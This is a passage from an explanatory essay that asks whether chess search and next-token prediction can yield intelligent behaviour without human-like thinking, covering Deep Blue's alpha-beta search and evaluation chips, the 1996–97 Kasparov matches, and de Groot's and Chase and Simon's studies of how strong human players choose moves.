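# Can Fast, Simple Procedures Produce Smart Behaviour Without Human-Like Thinking? Chess Search and Next-Token Prediction

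## The question and the terms it depends on

Researchers in artificial intelligence build machines to do things that people ordinarily do by thinking. The question of whether such machines have to think as people do is about as old as the field. It became concrete in chess and language, where machines now perform very well by repeating a procedure that does not look like anything a person does.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Before each move it scored an enormous number of positions that might arise, far more than any person could. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives the rates as 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue and two a second for Kasparov. Speed had been part of the plan for years. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that with an earlier machine he had wanted to see what would happen if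 a known type of chess computer ran about a thousand times faster.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from the text so far, adds one piece to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. People, by contrast, mostly seem to have something to say before they have the words for it. Yet models trained to predict the next word have scored well on examinations written for people, a result that Pothos and Widdows (2025) call surprising in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*.

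The competence of chess programs and language models might come from the step the machine repeats, the knowledge that step draws on, or the amount of computation. The two cases also raise the broader questions of whether intelligence needs human-like thinking and whether it has to be one process or can be an assembly of parts. Some of the disagreement is over words. "Search" and "simple" each have several meanings, and an argument that is sound on one meaning can fail on another.

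### Search, evaluation functions and policies

Search means generating options or continuations and comparing them to choose one. A driver who traces three routes on a map and takes the shortest has searched. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Problem Solving as Search*, describes this as computation inside the agent, unlike lifting cushions to find lost keys or looking something up on the web. It also explains why search is often impractical without extra knowledge about where to look. With a modern encryption code, anyone can list possible keys and test whether a given key works, but neither people nor computers can find the right one in a realistic time.

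Chess has the same difficulty. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, took a typical position to offer about 30 legal moves. One move by each side then gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. Shannon calculated that a machine examining a million of these lines of play every second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop looking long before the end of the game and estimate which side has the better position.

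That estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's example starts with the values beginners learn: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. The program adds up White's pieces and subtracts Black's. It then takes off half a point for each weak pawn of certain kinds and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, again counting White minus Black. Suppose White has a queen, Black has two rooks, and all else is equal. White is then one point behind. If White also has eight more legal moves than Black, that adds 0.8 and brings the score to −0.2, which is close to even. Shannon offered the half-point and tenth-point values as rough guesses, and he warned that particular positions can contradict any such principle.

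Some games allow an exact evaluation of each position. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles, and the one who takes the last match wins. The player about to move loses against correct play if, when the pile sizes are written in binary one under another, every column has an even number of ones. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move should lose. A machine with this rule plays perfectly by looking only at the positions it can reach with its next move. Westinghouse built and exhibited such a machine. Shannon thought that chess would probably never yield such a formula.

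A policy is a rule that maps a situation directly to a choice, or to probabilities over choices. "List the legal moves and play the first" is a policy for chess, and so is "play a legal move at random". Both play very badly; Shannon tried a few games against the random one and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves. But he also imagined a "dictionary" that gives the correct move for every possible position. A machine with this dictionary would play perfect chess without searching during the game. The obstacle is the dictionary's size, roughly 10^43 entries. Searching and following a policy therefore differ not in quality but in when the work is done, since a searcher does it when the choice comes up and a good policy contains work that a person or an earlier process has already done.

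### Networks, training and ratings

In modern systems the evaluation function or the policy is usually a neural network, which is in effect a very long arithmetical formula. The network takes in numbers that represent the input and processes them in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. What a network computes depends on its weights. Pothos and Widdows put the number of weights in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, at approximately one trillion.

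Shannon wrote his handful of coefficients by hand, but nobody could write a trillion weights that way, so training sets them. Training starts with roughly random weights, runs the network on an example and measures how far the output falls short on some objective. It then calculates for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have improved the result, shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction, and repeats the process with the next example.

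A language model's training examples are stretches of text cut into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "cat" is likely to be one token, while a rare word such as "zugzwang" may take several. The objective is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens so far. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", training raises the probability of "Paris" after the first five words. The text supplies the right answer, so people don't have to label it.

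Reinforcement learning trains a system on how well its whole outputs or actions succeed, whereas next-token training rewards it for matching text people have written. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward a way of succeeding that no person has ever used. In chess, the signal might be only that the game was lost, without identifying which of the 40 moves was to blame. In 1950 Shannon sketched a similar idea, a higher-level program that would change the coefficients of the evaluation function according to the results of games, though he did not find the methods known to him practical. Pothos and Widdows recount that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, later learned by playing against itself, with no human input except the rules.

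Claims about playing strength need a scale, and chess players use the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. If A and B are the ratings of two players, the first player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equally rated players each expect to score 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent expects about 0.76, and one rated 400 points above expects about 0.91. After a game, a player's rating rises or falls depending on how far the result was above or below the prediction. The formula uses only rating differences, so a club could add 500 points to every member's rating without changing any prediction for games within the club. A rating of 2500 among computers that play one another, or on a website, is therefore not directly comparable with 2500 among human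 tournament players.

### Three senses of "simple"

People who call chess search or next-token prediction simple may mean that the procedure has a short description, that each step takes little computation, or that the system stores little knowledge. An everyday object can be simple in one of these senses and far from simple in another.

A pocket calculator that only adds is simple in all of these ways. It adds the columns from right to left and carries when a sum passes nine. Each step involves two or three digits, and the calculator stores no list of answers. The procedure for looking up a word in a printed dictionary is just as quick to describe, and each step takes just as little work. The reader compares the word with the one at the top of the page, then turns forwards or back. But the procedure is useless without the dictionary's tens of thousands of entries, which took lexicographers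 years to write.

A procedure with a short description can have easy or difficult steps. Suppose someone uses the same dictionary backwards, to find a word whose meaning they can describe but which they cannot remember. The instruction still fits on one line (read the definitions in order and stop at the one that fits), and the stored knowledge is the same. But each step now requires judging whether a definition matches a meaning, which more or less requires understanding the language. A full description of a scientific calculator would be long, because it has separate routines for sines, logarithms, roots and so on, but each step is a small operation on digits.

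The number of steps a procedure needs is a separate measure of simplicity. Shannon's plan of following every line of play to the end of the game has a short description, steps that each take little computation, and no stored knowledge beyond the rules of chess, but it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. His dictionary of positions needs hardly any steps but an impossible amount of storage. In Nim, a few lines of arithmetic give perfect play, so very good performance sometimes does come from a procedure that is simple in every sense, including the number of steps, but this is possible only because the game has a formula.

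Whether a language model counts as a simple procedure depends on whether the term refers to the loop that generates text or to the whole system. The loop adds one token after another and can be described in one sentence. Each step, however, is a forward pass through what may be hundreds of billions of weights, which hold whatever training has extracted from an enormous body of text. "A simple procedure produces intelligent behaviour" is a fair description of the loop but a very inaccurate one of the whole system, because it leaves out what the weights contain.

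### Same result, same process

A machine can match a person's results without matching the person's process, but it is easy to assume that the same results imply the same process. Shannon gives the example of an automaton, exhibited in the nineteenth century, that appeared to play chess. Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay to prove that it hid a human player. He was right, but his inference from the automaton's results was bad. He argued that a machine that always won would be as easy to design as one that won occasionally, so an automaton that sometimes lost had to contain a man.

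Shannon wanted his program's strategy to be "matched to the capacities and weakness of the computer" rather than copied from people, which meant using more brute calculation than a human player would. Pothos and Widdows make the same distinction for the field as a whole, between building systems that behave intelligently and re-creating human intelligence, and say that researchers took some time to see the difference.

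A human-like process is one that reaches its result, whatever that is, by steps and representations similar to a person's. Whether a process counts as human-like depends on how detailed the comparison is. Shannon observed that chess players, like his machine, follow lines of play to a quiet position, judge that position, and choose the line that comes out best against good replies. The two are similar in outline, but the resemblance may be slight when one compares how many positions each examines or how each picks the lines worth following.

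Good results are weak evidence about any of this. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of recent chess studies covering people, conventional chess programs and language models, and did not accept strong moves alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning. They are equally careful about explanations, since a language model's fluent reason for a move may be unrelated to the computation that produced the move.

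Competence in one task is also different from competence in many. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Pothos and Widdows suspect that people hesitate to call Deep Blue intelligent more because it could only play chess than because it used brute force. They find it odd that we may well call a person intelligent for being exceptionally good at arithmetic, but not a machine designed for it. Presumably this is because a person with one such ability tends to have others, while a machine may not. Language models can do far more than Deep Blue could, but their abilities are uneven. The second International AI Safety Report, excerpted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), says that leading systems have achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks.

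### Where search enters a language model

Next-token prediction is not itself a search algorithm. The network is a policy because a forward pass goes straight from the text so far to probabilities over the next token. That single pass scores all the possible tokens, but the procedure does not write out a continuation, evaluate it and go back to try another. Ciancarini and Pareschi make the corresponding point about chess, where language models, unlike conventional programs, have no explicit search through possible games in their design. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can nevertheless produce something like look-ahead inside the network.

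Search occurs in two other places, one of which is training. Training searches the possible settings of the weights for one that predicts text well. This is search in a looser sense than a chess program's, since training repeatedly calculates which small change would help and makes it, rather than listing rival settings and testing each one. The timing also differs, because Deep Blue searched afresh before its moves, whereas a language model's training is finished before a user asks it anything, and the results stay in the weights.

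The other place, in some systems, is the generation of answers. A program can have the model draft several continuations, score them and keep the best. Pothos and Widdows describe related techniques that break a problem into steps or use extra computation to check and revise an answer, which they liken to the advice to think before you speak. Developers now widely use extra computation at answering time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Not all of this computation is search. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning without comparing options has only applied its policy more times. If it drafts five answers and a verifier (a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right) picks the one to submit, the system as a whole has searched among options produced by next-token prediction.

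## How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue followed a plan that Shannon published in 1950, several years before any program could play a complete game. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote that chess machines still followed it in outline. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. This produces a game tree, with the present position at the root and a branch for every move. At some depth the program stops, scores the positions at the ends of the branches (the leaves) with its evaluation function, and works back from those scores to a move. Programmers count depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

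### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose White can choose between three moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. Scores are from White's point of view, so higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Score at first sight | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Value if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

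A greedy program, which scores only the positions directly after its own moves, plays B because 6 is the highest of those scores. But Black would answer B with the reply that leads to 2. The 9 in that row doesn't matter, since White only gets it if Black makes a mistake. The minimax rule assumes good play from both sides, so it takes the lowest score when Black chooses and the highest when White chooses. A is then worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 4, so White plays C, even though it had the lowest immediate score. In a deeper tree, the program alternates between lowest and highest in the same way, one ply at a time, from the leaves back to the root.

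A program can get the same answer with less work by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice. Suppose it has found that A is worth 3, and the first reply it tries against B scores 2. Black can hold B to 2 or less by choosing that reply, so B cannot beat A and the program skips B's second reply. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds that the program updates during the search.

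How much it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it starts with C, which is worth 4, one reply is enough to dismiss each of A and B, so the program scores four leaves instead of six. If it tries B, then A, then C, it has to score all six.

In chess this matters enormously. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average number of legal moves at about 35. Twelve plies, or six moves by each player, then give 35^12 lines of play, about 3.4 × 10^18. In the 1997 match Deep Blue examined 126 million positions a second on average, and at that rate it would have needed some 850 years to score them all. If the program always tries the best move first, the number of leaves for W moves per turn and D plies falls to

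W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For twelve plies this is 35^6 + 35^6 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^9, which takes 29 seconds. The exponent is halved because a bad move needs only one good answer to dismiss it, so roughly every second ply has one branch instead of 35. Plain minimax could complete six plies in three minutes at Deep Blue's speed, but not seven. Alpha-beta can about double the depth.

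The best move is not known before the search, so real programs can only estimate which moves to try first. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then other moves, with those in the centre of the board before those at the edges. The machine also searched to a small depth first and then repeatedly searched one ply deeper, using the results of each round to improve the move order for the next.

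### Type A and Type B

Shannon used the name Type A for a search that follows every move to the same fixed depth, and he thought it was a poor method. Even scoring one position every millionth of a second, a speed he called very optimistic, a machine would need more than 16 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side. It would stop there even if a king was in check, and it would spend much of its time on pointless moves. He preferred Type B, which is closer to how strong players calculate. It drops unpromising moves and follows forceful ones, such as checks and captures, until the position settles down.

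Early programmers mostly took his advice. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms made Type A programs stronger. Type B's weakness is that somebody has to write the rule for which moves to drop. Marsland calls this sort of pruning error-prone and dangerous. In the small tree above, for example, C looked worst at first, so a program that kept only the two most promising moves would never have found it. Alpha-beta avoids this problem because it drops a branch only after proving that the branch is irrelevant.

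### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth can end in a position where the evaluation function gives a misleading score. In Shannon's example, the last ply is White's queen taking Black's, so the function scores White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to take back. Shannon concluded that the function makes sense only in quiet, or quiescent, positions.

Programmers therefore added a quiescence search at the leaves. In its simplest form, as Hsu describes it, the side to move can either accept the current score or make a capture. After a capture, the opponent has the same choice, and this continues until no captures remain or one side stops. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played about as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Four extra plies can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, whereas quiescence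 search usually multiplies it by two to four.

But quiescence search leaves a more awkward error, known as the horizon effect. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. If the bishop retreats, another pawn advances and the bishop has nowhere to go. A program that searches three plies and then tries captures can detect this. It then examines a pawn push in the centre. White pushes the pawn, Black takes it, the bishop retreats, and the three plies are used up. The quiescence search misses the loss of the bishop because the move that traps it is a pawn advance, not a capture. The program calculates that White has saved the bishop by giving up only a pawn, so it pushes the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is in just as much danger, and now the best score comes from giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched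 programs go on like this for five or six moves, until a winning position was hopeless.

People could exploit the error. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), an article first published in 1983, showed how to draw a lost endgame against a commercial chess computer by leaving the computer's doomed knight on the board instead of taking it. The computer then gave away the pawns it needed to win, one after another, because each sacrifice pushed the loss of the knight beyond the depth of its search.

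Berliner also described the opposite error, where a program takes a small gain too early because the larger one lies past the last ply it searches. In one of his positions, White can push a pawn and win a knight for it within three plies, but two quiet bishop moves would ensure that the pawn becomes a queen.

Berliner argued that searching deeper only moves both errors further away. Programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, which he took as a sign that the whole approach was near its limit. His own program used detailed descriptions of the position to keep the tree very narrow. It regularly looked 10 plies ahead when the best of the others managed about 5, but it did not play good chess. Berliner seems to have been right that deeper search would not remove the errors, but wrong that the approach was near its limit. Deep Blue still had an evaluation function, a maximum depth and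 a quiescence search, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built it, acknowledge in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it could still suffer from horizon effects.

### The machine

Shannon would have liked a computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit, but thought it would cost too much. Deep Blue had 480 such organs, each a chip that could generate moves, search a few plies and evaluate positions on its own, at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for a single position.

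The chips sat in an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, 16 chips to each. Hsu describes how the processors and chips would share a 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies in software, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then searched four plies further from these positions, again multiplying them by about a thousand, and the chips did the last four plies and the quiescence search. The software handled fewer than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth. This was useful because the software was easy to change and could include elaborate rules about which lines to pursue, while the form of the chips' search was fixed in the hardware.

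Campbell and colleagues report that Deep Blue searched about 100 million positions a second where there were long forcing sequences and close to 200 million in quieter play. The often-quoted 200 million is therefore closer to its speed in quiet positions than to its average, which was 126 million across match searches longer than a minute. In three minutes Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, so it covered every sequence of moves to that depth except those that alpha-beta had ruled out.

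At its average speed, Deep Blue could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes, roughly six times the 3.7 billion leaves of a perfectly ordered 12-ply tree. Part of the difference is probably due to imperfect move ordering, and much of the rest to the quiescence search and the extra plies on selected lines.

The chips also spent much of their time waiting or doing unnecessary work. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among many processors because the result of one branch determines whether the next is worth searching. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that the full machine was about 8% efficient in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. At those rates, the 480 chips did about as much useful work as 40 to 60 perfectly efficient chips.

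### Scoring one position

Most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was in its evaluation function. The position before Deep Blue's 37th move, as White, in the second game of the 1997 match shows how the function worked. Each side has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's rooks are one behind the other on the a-file, the column at the left-hand edge of the board, and there are no pawns on that file. Suppose a search has reached this position as a leaf.

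The chip starts with the fast evaluation, which takes one clock cycle. This evaluation adds up the values of the pieces, adjusts them for the squares they stand on, and includes a few other large terms that are easy to compute. Material is level here, so the fast score is presumably near zero. If the search has already found White a line that wins a rook, the chip can reject the position on this score alone and skip the slow evaluation. Such cases are common because a full-width search includes many terrible moves. Hsu says that in a typical 12-ply search, 60% to 90% of positions are out of balance by more than a pawn. Only about 15% of positions need the slow evaluation.

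If White's best line so far is also worth about zero, the fast score doesn't settle anything and the chip has to run the slow evaluation. This goes across the board one file at a time and takes 11 cycles. On each file it looks up, among other things, one value for White's rooks and one for Black's, in a table that Campbell and colleagues explain in detail. The entry depends on five facts:

- whether there is an enemy pawn on the file;
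- what stands in the rook's way or guards the far end of the file, in four grades;
- whether the rook's own side has a pawn on the file;
- how many of that side's rooks on the file are not stuck behind their own pawns (none, one or two);
- how close the file is to the centre, in four grades.

This makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each colour. On the a-file there are no pawns and White has two free rooks, but the file is as far from the centre as possible and a black rook guards the other end. Black's other rook is on the c-file behind a black pawn, so the table counts no free rooks there.

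The entry contains a base value, which the chip adds to the score, and two multipliers, one for when the players have castled on the same side and one for when they have castled on opposite sides. If the enemy king is next to the file, the multipliers count the rooks again as a threat to it. Black's king is far away on the g-file, so the multipliers have no effect in this position.

Deep Blue also gave a bonus to a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. The capture would move the pawn off the file and open it, so the rook received about half the value of an open file in advance. Campbell and colleagues say that this was critically important in the second game. A chess teacher would explain this sort of thing, but the search was unlikely to discover it without help if the benefit came more than a dozen plies later.

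The slow evaluation goes through many other features in the same way. In this position each side has a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop. The two bishops move on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw more likely if the heavier pieces are exchanged. Deep Thought 2, an earlier machine in the series, could not detect such bishops in hardware. Its programmers added a correction in software, which slowed the machine down and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. Deep Blue's chip had a set of registers to handle opposite-coloured bishops.

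The score was essentially the sum of all these values, and the chip could recognise about 8,000 features. Some values changed with the situation. For example, king safety counted in full when most of the pieces were on the board, but for almost nothing in an endgame. A separate program adjusted the values before each search to suit the current position. People had set most of the values by hand. In one of the few attempts at automatic tuning, a program that learned from expert choices showed that the values for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the 1997 match.

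Outside the chips, Deep Blue also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, mostly the work of grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and databases that covered every endgame with five or fewer pieces. When the book ran out, it used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or with success. If one move's bonus was far above the others, Deep Blue could play it immediately without searching, following a policy taken from human games.

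### Following forcing lines to 40 plies

Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Thought 2, once lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had evidently searched much deeper. Campbell and colleagues concluded that strong players can calculate well beyond the depth any conceivable machine could reach by treating all lines equally. They kept the full-width search, which they called insurance against simple errors, and added plies on lines where moves were forced.

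Here a move counts as forced if it scores much better than all the alternatives, as the only good reply to a check does. Deep Blue gave credit for forced replies, in quarters of a ply, and lengthened a line only when enough credit had built up. The threshold was 2. Searching two plies deeper for every pair of forcing and forced moves does not work, because such pairs are so common that the search practically never ends. Suppose each forced reply in a series of checks earns 0.75. After two replies the credit is 1.5, which is below the threshold. After three it is 2.25, so the program adds a ply to the line, deducts 1 and continues with 1.25. The search therefore keeps getting deeper during a long series of checks, but an isolated check does not extend it.

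In the main line of play, where both sides make their best moves, both may often be forced. With a single account, credit would pile up at every move and the line would grow without end. The program therefore kept a separate account for each side, and when one side used its credit, the other lost the same amount.

The program had several ways to decide which moves deserved credit. One was to let a side pass, which the rules of chess do not allow. If that side then lost quickly, it must have been facing a threat. The program also gave large credits when there was only one legal move, since there was nothing else to examine if that move turned out badly. The designers found that this extra searching typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies, but they thought it was a good use of the machine's speed.

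To see how deep these lines went, the designers ran tests on Deep Blue Jr., a version that used a single node of the supercomputer. In the position with the doubled rooks, at a nominal depth of 12 plies, the software alone searched some lines to 23 plies. The chips typically added 6 to 16 more, for a total of 29 to 39. The total was 30 to 40 for a position from the fifth game, which at first glance didn't seem to have many forcing moves. These totals are estimates based on simulations, because the designers could not directly measure the search depth on the chips. Hsu gives about 40 plies for the match itself.

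In Shannon's terms, Deep Blue was therefore a Type A program for about 12 plies and something like a Type B program after that. This avoided the main danger of Type B. If Deep Blue misjudged which moves were forcing, it could waste time or miss a deep combination, but it would not overlook a move within the first dozen plies.

### The two matches

The first version of Deep Blue, which had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, played Kasparov in February 1996. The score was 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two. Hsu writes that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses and that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice."

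The team more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch. But they had decided that the search was good enough, and Campbell and colleagues say that they spent the vast majority of their time between the matches on the evaluation function. They redesigned it and increased the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed problems from the games against Kasparov, and others came from test games against Benjamin, who became a consultant after beating a small version of the machine 2–0. The team hardly changed the code that divided the search among the processors, although it was inefficient and Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster.

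A test with a single chip suggests that this was a sensible choice. A hardware fault had slowed the chip to 7% to 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. It still won all ten games it played against two of the leading commercial programs. The evaluation function probably explains the wins, at least in part, since the chip had no real speed advantage and Hsu noticed that his chips repeatedly exploited the programs' poor evaluation of positions. He also warned that results between machines are weak evidence of strength against people.

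Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov's rating was about 2815, and Hsu put Deep Blue's performance at about 2875, which is what the Elo formula gives for that score. He did not take the figure very seriously, because six games are too few to measure anyone's strength. The match also doesn't show how much of the improvement since 1996 came from the evaluation function, because the machine had also become faster.

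Kasparov came to suspect that people had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. When asked about this after the third game, he brought up Diego Maradona's handball goal against England in 1986. In August he claimed more explicitly, according to the Croatian news agency Hina, that the grandmasters Illescas, Benjamin, De Firmian and Fedorowicz had interfered in the match. He complained that the machine's "logic" had changed from time to time, and that it had sometimes taken 13 minutes over a move instead of the programmed three.

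IBM denied the charge. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, the company said people had intervened only between games, as the rules allowed, to fix bugs. IBM weakened its case by refusing another match and withholding the machine's detailed logs until it had retired Deep Blue.

Deep Blue's ordinary rules for managing its time explain the 13 minutes. It had a normal time target for each move and a second limit, which its designers called panic time, of about a third of the time remaining. It continued past the normal target if, for example, the score of its best move had just dropped sharply. It had two hours to make 40 moves, and a third of the remaining time was at least 13 minutes as long as it had at least 39 minutes left. Campbell and colleagues say that Deep Blue frequently met the conditions for panic time but used the whole allowance only once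 in the match.

The four grandmasters whom Kasparov accused had prepared the opening book, so some of the machine's moves were theirs, but they had chosen those moves before the games began. Hsu openly says that the team altered the weights of some features between games, which could explain changes in the machine's style.

IBM's account was not entirely straightforward either. The Conversation says that the company denied adapting the program to Kasparov's style of play. Yet the designers had added features in response to his 1996 games and had prepared most extensively for the opening lines they expected against him, though none of the lines prepared specially for him came up. None of this strictly rules out interference, and repeating the searches could not have done so either, because small timing differences between processors meant that Deep Blue did not always search the same position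 in the same way. But the complaints that Hina reported can all be explained without a hidden player.

### How simple Deep Blue was

Deep Blue's central rule, minimax, can be described in a sentence or two, and Campbell and colleagues print their version, with alpha-beta and the credit system, in 37 lines. However, one of those lines calls the routine that decides how much credit a move deserves, which they say "hides a wealth of details". The features of the evaluation function take up a separate appendix, which still describes them only briefly. The machine as a whole was therefore not simple to describe.

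How much computation each step took depends on the hardware. A chip processed a position in about ten clock cycles on average, but only because Hsu had built the calculation into its circuits. A general-purpose computer would have needed tens of thousands of instructions per position.

Deep Blue stored much less knowledge than a large language model but much more than Shannon's handful of coefficients. Nearly all of this knowledge came from people, who chose the features and set most of their values. Grandmasters supplied the opening moves. The main exception was the endgame databases, which contained exact results.

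"Brute force" best describes the number of steps in Deep Blue's search, which covered tens of billions of positions for one move, most of which no sensible player would consider. Shannon applied the phrase more broadly, even to his selective Type B design, which he compared to a beginner who has learned some principles and has tremendous energy for calculation but no experience of the game. By that standard Deep Blue was also a brute-force machine, although its designers had given it far more than a beginner's principles. Many people use "brute force" to mean speed with no knowledge of chess, which does not describe Deep Blue. The team already had a fast machine in 1996, and after losing with it they spent most of the next year improving how it evaluated positions.

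## How strong human players choose a move

Much of what psychologists know about how strong players choose a move goes back to experiments that Adriaan de Groot began in 1938. De Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international chess player. He showed people an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if in a tournament. His subjects ranged from club players to two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

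De Groot (1978) reported in *Thought and Choice in Chess* that 19 players spent about 15 minutes each on the position he used most. They considered about five first moves each on average, and between them they considered only 22 of the 56 legal moves.

The players described roughly the same steps. They took in the position, found a few moves worth considering (called candidate moves), calculated what might follow, judged the results and made a decision. But they often went back to an earlier step.

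### Perceiving the position

Players usually spent about three minutes looking over the position. They compared the two sides' pieces, noticed threats and formed a first opinion of who was better. De Groot warned that this phase was largely a product of the experiment, since in a real game the position is not new to the player.

In 1944 de Groot tested how much players take in during the first few seconds. Four people, including him and Euwe, looked at positions from master games for between 2 and 15 seconds and then tried to reconstruct them. De Groot gave points mainly for pieces in the right place. Over 14 positions, he and Euwe each scored 93%. A former champion of Utrecht scored 68% and a weaker player 51%, even though those two sometimes had slightly longer to look.

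Euwe did not seem to remember positions piece by piece. After seeing one position for five seconds, he placed all 22 pieces correctly, but he had inferred one of them. He remembered that Black's king was completely shut in, so a piece had to be on a certain square beside it, and he concluded that it was a knight. He had also noticed the only winning move in those five seconds.

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested whether masters simply have better memories by comparing a master, a good club player and a beginner. The master was Hans Berliner, who also described the horizon effect. Each player looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and then tried to set them up from memory. On the first attempt, Berliner placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scrambled, playing strength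 made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single units. If short-term memory has room for about five items, a player whose chunks each hold four or five pieces can remember more than 20 pieces. To identify the chunks, they filmed players copying a position that the players could look at freely. Pieces that a player put down after a single glance tended to be related, such as a row of pawns or a piece and its defender. Pieces put down just before and just after a look back at the original were related little more often than chance would predict.

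Only three players took part, and each tried to memorise just four scrambled boards, but the main result has held up. *Templates in Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) still describes the differences between players on scrambled boards as minimal.

The theory had to be revised because, as Gobet (1998) explains in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, it assumed that even experts take about eight seconds to store a chunk in long-term memory, and experiments showed that they are faster. Gobet and Simon added templates. A template is a large familiar pattern, such as the usual arrangement of pieces in a particular opening, with blanks for the details that vary. A master who recognises the pattern already knows most of the position and only has to fill in the blanks.

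### Candidate moves and calculation

On this theory, remembering positions helps a master choose a move because familiar patterns bring moves to mind. In a simple example from Gobet and Simon, an open file prompts the player to consider moving a rook onto it. A master presumably knows a great many such connections, most of them more specific and harder to put into words. This would explain how a master can think of a few sensible moves without going through all the legal ones.

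Players then go back and forth between these moves as they calculate. In the position with 56 legal moves, one club player first looked at a knight capture three times in a row. The player then looked at a pawn advance, a rook move, the knight capture again, a bishop move, the pawn advance again, and the bishop move twice more. After 16 minutes, the player chose the bishop move.

De Groot called this progressive deepening. At first a player calculates a line or two to see whether a move is worth pursuing. Later they calculate further, and towards the end they try to show that the move is better than the others. Deep Blue also searched the same moves repeatedly, one ply deeper each time, but it applied the same scoring rules in every round. Human players, however, change what they are looking for as they go. If an attack fails because the enemy king escapes, the player may start again with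 a move that cuts off the escape.

In nearly two thirds of de Groot's records, players returned to a move after turning to a different one. According to Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*, the grandmaster Alexander Kotov told players instead to list all their candidate moves at the start and examine each branch only once. He thought going back wasted time and showed a lack of confidence. One of de Groot's weaker players came close to Kotov's ideal, going through nine moves in 28 minutes without returning to any, and de Groot considered this a fault.

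### Judgement and decision

Players preferred to stop calculating when the position was calm. If a piece was still under attack or a recapture was due, they usually calculated a step further, much as Deep Blue did in its quiescence search. They then judged the position and took account of how reliable that judgement was.

How much the players checked before deciding depended on the time left, the difficulty of the position and the risk. They also tried to avoid unnecessary analysis. In the position with 56 legal moves, one master noticed the strongest move, a bishop capture, and thought it left White better. He put it aside to look at a different bishop move because, he explained, if that was even stronger, he would not have to work out all the consequences of the capture.

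Paul Keres, one of the grandmasters, settled on the same capture after six minutes. He had mentioned 22 moves and looked no more than five plies ahead, but he said White would win. De Groot found that players almost always had an incomplete case for the move they chose, as Keres did. They filled the gap with a feeling or a hunch, which in Keres's case was right.

### Recognition or calculation

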